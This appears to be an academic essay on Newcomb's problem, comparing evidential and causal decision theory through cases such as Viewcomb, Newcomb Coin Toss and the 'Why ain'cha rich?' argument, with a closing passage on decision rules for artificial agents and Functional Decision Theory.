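General Preference Reflection narrows the disagreement further. The evidential decision theorist agrees that taking both boxes is better both given that A holds $10 and given that A is empty. She denies only that she may infer from this that taking both boxes is better now, because her act is evidence about whether A is empty. Anyone who appeals to the principle has to defend that inference without relying on the causal formula.

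The case of the informed friend supports part of this defence. A friend who had looked inside box A would advise you to take both boxes, even if that friend were an evidential decision theorist. But you already know what the advice will be, so hearing it tells you nothing about what is in the box. The evidential decision theorist can say that the acts are no longer evidence about the money for your friend, who ranks them after looking inside, but that they are still evidence for you.

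The story also needs a limit on what the friend knows. If he somehow knows whether you will win Schwarz's lottery, and he judges acts by their news value, he will tell you to save your dollar whether you will win or lose. But you should still buy the ticket. One could stipulate that he knows only about things your act can't affect, or that he judges acts by their effects, but either would bring causation into the premise.

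Limiting the friend's knowledge to facts already settled when you choose is less partisan. This restriction excludes the lottery and keeps box A, without mentioning causes. The friend example therefore gives the principle some independent support, though mainly for people undecided about Newcomb's problem, since a one-boxer can reject the friend's advice without contradicting herself.

### What is objectively best

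Desire Reflection might also draw support from the idea that some acts are better than others in light of all the facts, including those the agent doesn't know. Spencer and Wells (2019), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, define the actual value of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. They think actual value determines whether a choice is objectively right.

A rational choice need not be objectively right. Suppose you can take one of three boxes. The middle box contains $9, and one of the outer boxes contains $10 while the other is empty. If you don't know which outer box has the $10, it is rational to take the middle box, even though the box with $10 is objectively better.

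In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent knows which option has the greater actual value. She doesn't know how much money there is, but she knows that the two boxes together contain more than the opaque box alone. Spencer and Wells argue that she is then rationally required to take both. They also require her knowledge to be stable, meaning that she would keep it on the supposition that she chooses that option. Mary meets this condition because, when she supposes that she will take both boxes, she still knows that taking both is better.

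Johnny's knowledge isn't stable in this way. If he becomes certain that he will not push the button, he knows that pushing would be better, but on the supposition that he pushes, he no longer knows it. The rule therefore gives a verdict about Mary without requiring Johnny to avoid regret, which is an advantage over Piaf's maxim. The rule also doesn't depend on standard causal decision theory, which Spencer and Wells think is sometimes wrong.

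One of Spencer and Wells's examples is the Frustrater, a reliable predictor. He lets the agent take an envelope containing $40, box A, or box B. The boxes contain $100 between them. He put all of it in B if he predicted that she would take A, and in A if he predicted B. If he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Spencer and Wells say that she should take the envelope. But the causal values of the two boxes always add to $100, so at least one box has a causal value of $50 or more.

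Because actual value is a causal notion, one-boxers can deny that it determines what is objectively right. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that one-boxers instead use the evidential value an act would have if the agent knew every fact that her choice gives no evidence about. In Newcomb's problem, those facts don't include the contents of the opaque box, so one-boxing comes out best.

Spencer and Wells reply with the Frustrater case. Suppose box A contains the $100. It seems obvious that taking A is objectively best, but Ahmed's quantity favours the envelope, because the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the boxes. This is a strong objection to the suggestion, provided that one thinks there is an objectively best choice.

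Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, cast doubt on that assumption. They reason that if options have objective values, it should always be permissible to choose an option you are certain has the most value. Evidential decision theory sometimes forbids this, so it is incompatible with objective values of any kind. According to the abstract, one author is inclined to give up objective value and the other to give up the theory. Schwarz reports that Ahmed doesn't believe in objective rightness.

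Someone who takes the $9 and then sees $10 in the box on the right would ordinarily say that the box on the right was the better choice. If Ahmed gives up objective value, he needs another account of what that remark means. Schwarz points out that giving up objective value also doesn't remove the problem, because General Preference Reflection still applies to more mundane questions. For example, the question of how much money is in box A has an answer whether or not options have objective values.

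### Paying not to look

Violating Desire Reflection can also affect what a person does. Wells shows this in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case called Viewcomb. It is the usual Newcomb problem, with $1,000 and a possible $1 million, except that you may look inside the opaque box for free before you choose, and you must pay a fee to choose without looking.

A causal decision theorist looks, and then takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. If she pays the fee and remains ignorant, she will take one. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works out the evidential values for a 90% reliable predictor:

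V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000.

Looking is therefore worth $101,000 to her, and not looking is worth $900,000 minus the fee, so she will pay up to $799,000 not to look. In Arntzenius's smaller version, Mary would pay up to $7 out of the $9 she expects from one-boxing.

Wells notes that this conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if doing so costs next to nothing. But the evidential decision theorist understands her situation. She sees looking as bad news because it means she will take both boxes, so the opaque one is probably empty. Wells also accepts that the evidential decision theorist ends up richer on average than the causal decision theorist, even after paying.

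In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) give a further defence of the evidential decision theorist who pays not to look. In their version, she pays $1 to stop her later self from making a choice that she now considers worse. She would rather bind herself to one-boxing at no cost and then look, but since she can't, paying to stay ignorant is her next best option.

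People often have good reason to restrict their later selves because they expect to reason badly or to want something different, as when they hand over their car keys before drinking. But the later self whom the evidential decision theorist pays to restrain has the same tastes, follows the same theory and knows more. The defence makes her conduct consistent, but it implies that she should treat a better-informed version of herself as she would treat a drunk one. I. J. Good's theorem and the informed friend both suggest that this is a mistake.

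Isaacs and Levinstein describe another case in which this defence isn't available. John's captors toss a fair coin and will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before doing either, they show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory in between. The light is normally green with probability 0.9 after heads and red with probability 0.9 after tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that the light in any later round is also red. He is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red, and he sees red now.

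If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, the two lights must be red then red, or green then red. In the red-red sequence, his payment fixed the second light, so only the first is informative, and the probability of torture is 90%. In the green-red sequence, the two signals cancel out, and the probability is 50%. Since he doesn't know which round he is in, his credence in torture is between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore good news, and evidential decision theory tells him to pay if he dreads torture enough. But he can't change how the coin landed, and his payment doesn't protect him from any later mistake.

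Unlike Viewcomb, the example depends on a disputed view about how to update when you don't know what time it is. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their reasoning fails if your credence about how the coin landed should change only in response to evidence about what the world is like, not evidence about your own position in it.

Some evidential decision theorists would avoid paying in Viewcomb by denying that their theory recommends one-boxing. They argue that a reflective agent already knows the beliefs and desires that the predictor relied on, so her act gives her no further evidence about the box. She would then take both boxes and have no reversal to fear. Huttegger explains that Brian Skyrms found a gap in this argument, because deliberation can end with the two acts tied. Huttegger proposes models of deliberation that close the gap, but accepts that evidential and causal decision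 theory can still disagree when an agent expects to carry out her decisions imperfectly.

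## Does the greater wealth of one-boxers answer the argument?

An evidential decision theorist can answer the charge that she will foreseeably regret one-boxing by pointing out that she will also foreseeably be richer. By Mary's own estimate, one-boxers leave with $9 on average and two-boxers with $2. The evidential decision theorist can argue that it counts against a principle if it condemns the choice that makes people rich.

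This is the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend against Arntzenius. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in four steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing pays more on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
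4. Causal decision theory therefore commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to one-box. Wells warns against supporting this conclusion with the premise that rational people maximize expected return. The expected return on an act is its evidential expected utility, so that premise is evidential decision theory itself. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, from the fact that one-boxers are richer to the conclusion that they choose more rationally.

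### What the one-boxers were offered

Causal decision theorists explain the difference in another way. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, points out that a one-boxer who left with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who left with $1,000 would have had nothing by taking only one.

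Wells illustrates the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts $1 million in the opaque box if he judges that you have blue eyes, and otherwise leaves it empty. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, the one-boxers will be far richer. But they are richer because of their eyes, and each of them has left $1,000 behind. Evidential decision theorists agree that taking both boxes is right here, since someone who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the box from her choice. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar, except that the predictor detects some feature of the brain instead of blue eyes.

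Lewis did not expect his reply to convert anyone. He asked whether a predictor could instead leave a million only for people who violate evidential decision theory, and found the idea contradictory. Once the agent believes the predictor's announcement, the supposedly irrational choice becomes excellent news, so evidential decision theory recommends it. One-boxers can therefore deny that a predictor could openly reward irrationality, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

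Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the reply with an example from the debate about free will. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a neural pattern that must occur before Jones can decide to vote for McCain. If the chip detects it, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. Jones votes for Obama on his own, so Black does nothing. Following Harry Frankfurt, many philosophers hold that Jones still had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

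Ahmed then changes what the buttons do. Pressing "O" pays Jones $1,000 and pressing "M" pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern that must precede pressing "M", Black adds $1 million whichever button Jones presses. Jones presses "O" and gets $1,000. By the reasoning of the voting case, he had no opportunity to press "M" without getting the million. But nobody interfered with his choice, so he did have an opportunity to press "M", and therefore an opportunity to get the million.

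A two-boxer could answer that Jones couldn't have pressed "M" at that moment, because the pattern had not occurred. She could also reject the verdict about voting. Ahmed claims only that nobody can both accept that verdict and excuse two-boxers because they lacked opportunity.

### Betting on the Yankees

Arntzenius tries to give a case in which evidential decision theorists foreseeably end up poorer, which Lewis thought impossible. Mary is offered the two bets from Harry's example on each of a long series of games, of which the Yankees win 90%. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose.

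| Mary's bet | She hears that she will win | She hears that she will lose |
|---|---|---|
| Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Red Sox | $2 | −$1 |

The Red Sox bet has the higher evidential value in both columns, so Mary always backs the Red Sox. On average she receives

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.70,

a loss of 70 cents a game. According to Arntzenius, a causal decision theorist will ignore the announcements, always back the Yankees and gain 70 cents a game. He assumes in a footnote that she has no credences about which bet she will make, so that the announcement tells her nothing about the game.

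Ahmed and Price argue that the example is subtly incoherent, relying on Michael Dummett's discussion of belief in backward causation. Dummett held, roughly, that you can coherently believe your act brings about an earlier event only if you can't find out, independently of what you intend, whether the event happened. Mary's position looks strained in a similar way, because she hears how her bet will turn out and then deliberates as if the announcement would be true whichever bet she made.

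Chris Leong's forum post *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds* casts doubt on the way Mary assesses the bet she doesn't make. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and that Mary would back the Red Sox if told she will win and the Yankees if told she will lose. Either announcement would then be false, so a perfect predictor would have to keep quiet. What he can truthfully announce depends on how she would respond, and his telling her that she will win doesn't imply that she would have won with the other bet. The story itself is still possible, because Mary in fact always backs the Red Sox, so he can always tell her something true.

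The other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells, who accepts this objection, explains that what evidential decision theory recommends depends on what the agent knows. It recommends betting on the Yankees before the announcement and on the Red Sox afterwards. Among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do $1 better than those who bet on the Yankees. One gets the loss of 70 cents only by combining the recommendation made after the announcement with the average calculated before it.

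This is the pattern of Simpson's paradox again. People who back the Red Sox do better within each group but worse overall, because 90% of them hear that they will lose. Two-boxers can fairly say they are in the same position, since they do better than one-boxers both when box A is full and when it is empty, and worse only in the two groups combined.

Wells also finds a mistake in what Arntzenius expects of the causal decision theorist. Suppose she hears that she will lose, and let y be her credence that the Yankees will win. Then

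CU(Yankees) = y − 2(1 − y) = 3y − 2

CU(Red Sox) = −y + 2(1 − y) = 2 − 3y,

so the Yankees are the better bet only if y is greater than 2/3. If her bet is going to lose, however, the Yankees will win only if she backs the Red Sox. Her credence that she will back the Red Sox must therefore also be greater than 2/3. Now suppose that causal decision theory recommends the Yankees and that she foresees she will follow it. She is then confident that she will back the Yankees, which makes y low, and the theory doesn't recommend the Yankees after all.

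A causal decision theorist who can foresee her own choices therefore can't always back the Yankees. When she hears that she will lose, her preferences are as unstable as Psycho Johnny's. Wells adds that both she and the evidential decision theorist would pay a small fee to silence the predictor if they could. They would then both back the Yankees every time and do equally well.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

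Wells constructs another case to avoid these faults. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. You may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying seems absurd, since you could have the box for free and paying doesn't affect what is in it.

Once the coin has settled the contents, a predictor guesses whether you will buy the box and then sets a light.

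| | Box holds the check | Box holds the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| He predicts that you will take it for free | Light on | On or off at random |
| He predicts that you will buy it | On or off at random | Light off |

You can look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, the two choices have the following evidential values, excluding the fee.

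| What you have learned | Buying | Taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If you buy the box, the predictor foresaw it, and in that case he turns the light on only if the box holds the check. So buying proves that you have the check. If you take the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that you have the invoice, because a random setting could also have turned the light on. Now suppose the light is off. Taking the box for free proves that you have the invoice, while buying it leaves a one-in-three chance of the check. Buying is better news by about $333 whether the light is on or off. Wells shows that it is still better news if the predictor is only 99% reliable.

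An evidential decision theorist can work out beforehand that if she looks, she will buy the box, so looking is worth −$2,000 to her now. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free, so paying the fee is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. She therefore pays the fee and loses $1,000 a round on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light and takes the box for free whatever it shows, because buying costs $3,000 and changes nothing. She gains $1,000 a round on average.

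In Viewcomb, the evidential decision theorist also paid not to look, but she still ended up richer. Here she ends up poorer, and she can't attribute this to the offers she received, since a fair coin gives everyone the check half the time. Her preference also reverses no matter what she learns, so in this case violating General Preference Reflection regularly loses her money.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which this happens. He distinguishes four problems that the story might describe, and argues that evidential decision theorists do at least as well as their rivals in each. Weatherson explains that Ahmed objects to the comparison at the first stage because the evidential and causal decision theorists expect to follow different theories after seeing the light, and so have different evidence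 about what will happen.

Weatherson replies that this objection would also defeat the original argument. In Newcomb's problem, a person who expects to take both boxes thinks the opaque box is empty, while a person who expects to take one thinks it is full. If such differences in belief make a comparison of wealth unfair, one-boxers can't appeal to their greater wealth either.

### The power to bind oneself

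An evidential decision theorist would do as well as her rival in Newcomb Coin Toss if she could bind herself, before seeing the light, to look and then take the box for free. For example, she could write both decisions on a card and have someone else carry them out. She may therefore say that her losses come from her inability to bind herself, not from a fault in her theory. Wells traces this defence to a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. The defence relies on the principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves.

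Wells answers that the causal decision theorist can't bind herself either, yet she makes money, so the inability to bind oneself can't explain why only the evidential decision theorist does badly. He also rejects the principle, because a person who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem. A theory's bad advice in the original problem isn't excused by the good advice it would give her. He accepts a weaker principle, which excuses a theory if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding, but this doesn't excuse evidential decision theory, because causal decision theory does avoid the result.

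Wells's answer seems right. The evidential decision theorist needs to bind herself because she will no longer want the free box after she sees the light, whereas the causal decision theorist will still want it and so has no use for binding. The evidential decision theorist's losses therefore result from the reversal that Arntzenius objects to, and appealing to binding does not explain why that reversal is rational.

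### Whose wealth counts?

Weatherson's own example suggests that causal decision theorists shouldn't make too much of such victories. You see how a fair coin lands and then choose Up or Down. A demon has predicted your strategy but hasn't seen the coin. He hears your choice and guesses how the coin landed. If he learns nothing from your choice, he guesses at random.

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
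|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone chooses Up after heads. After tails, an evidential decision theorist expects the demon to have predicted her choice, so she values Up at 34, the average of 40 and 28, and Down at 44. She therefore chooses Down. The demon can then tell from her choices how the coin landed, so she gets either 40 or 44, for an average of 42. Gallow's version of causal decision theory recommends Up both times, so the demon can't tell how the coin landed, and the average payoff is 127. Weatherson notes that Arntzenius's version agrees with evidential decision theory here, so the comparison would count against Arntzenius too.

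If the 400 were less than 60, the evidential decision theorist would be richer. But that prize is available only after heads, when both theories recommend Up, so it is irrelevant to the choice after tails, the only one on which they differ. Weatherson concludes that evidential decision theorists can't coherently use the argument from wealth, because it depends on which theory it would have been best to adopt from the start, and their theory doesn't evaluate choices that way.

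Arntzenius also considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which Mary sees into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor puts $10 in box A only for people who will take A alone even after seeing the contents. Followers of evidential and causal decision theory both take both boxes, so they find A empty and leave with the $1 in box B. People who would leave the visible dollar behind get $10. Arntzenius calls them insane and denies that their wealth makes them more rational.

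According to Schwarz, Ahmed answers that a result counts as foreseeable only if the agent can predict it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Someone who sees an empty box can't foresee getting $10 from it. Schwarz objects that judging a rule by its average payoff given the agent's evidence and her act is the same as judging it by evidential decision theory. He would compare only people who face the same facts outside their control, which in Newcomb's problem means the same contents in the opaque box. Two-boxers then always get more money. He admits that he has no neutral justification for this comparison, and holds that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

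Newcomb Coin Toss only partly resolves this disagreement. Wells ensures that both agents face the same odds of getting the check, but Ahmed also wants them to have the same evidence about their later choices. Even so, the evidential decision theorist has weak grounds for objecting to the comparison, since by her own calculation she would do better if she could make herself follow causal decision theory.

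### Choosing a rule in advance

Arntzenius does not discuss artificial intelligence, but the designer of an artificial agent may be able to fix its decision rule before any prediction is made. Suppose a 90% reliable predictor will inspect the agent's program and then fill box A. Writing a one-boxing program helps cause the $10 to be there, so even a causal decision theorist values that program at $9 and a two-boxing program at $2. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction. But he adds that your later self would then be an automaton carrying out a plan and would no longer be making a decision. An agent that can still choose after the predictor has filled the boxes can't affect their contents.

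*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes a rule that removes this difference between designer and agent. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome. It therefore one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and, as Schwarz reports, does so even when both boxes are transparent, which Arntzenius calls insane. A designer who expects the agent to face such predictors has a good reason to install the rule, because agents who follow it get the money. This is compatible with the standard view, which Schwarz describes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that it would sometimes be better to be irrational.
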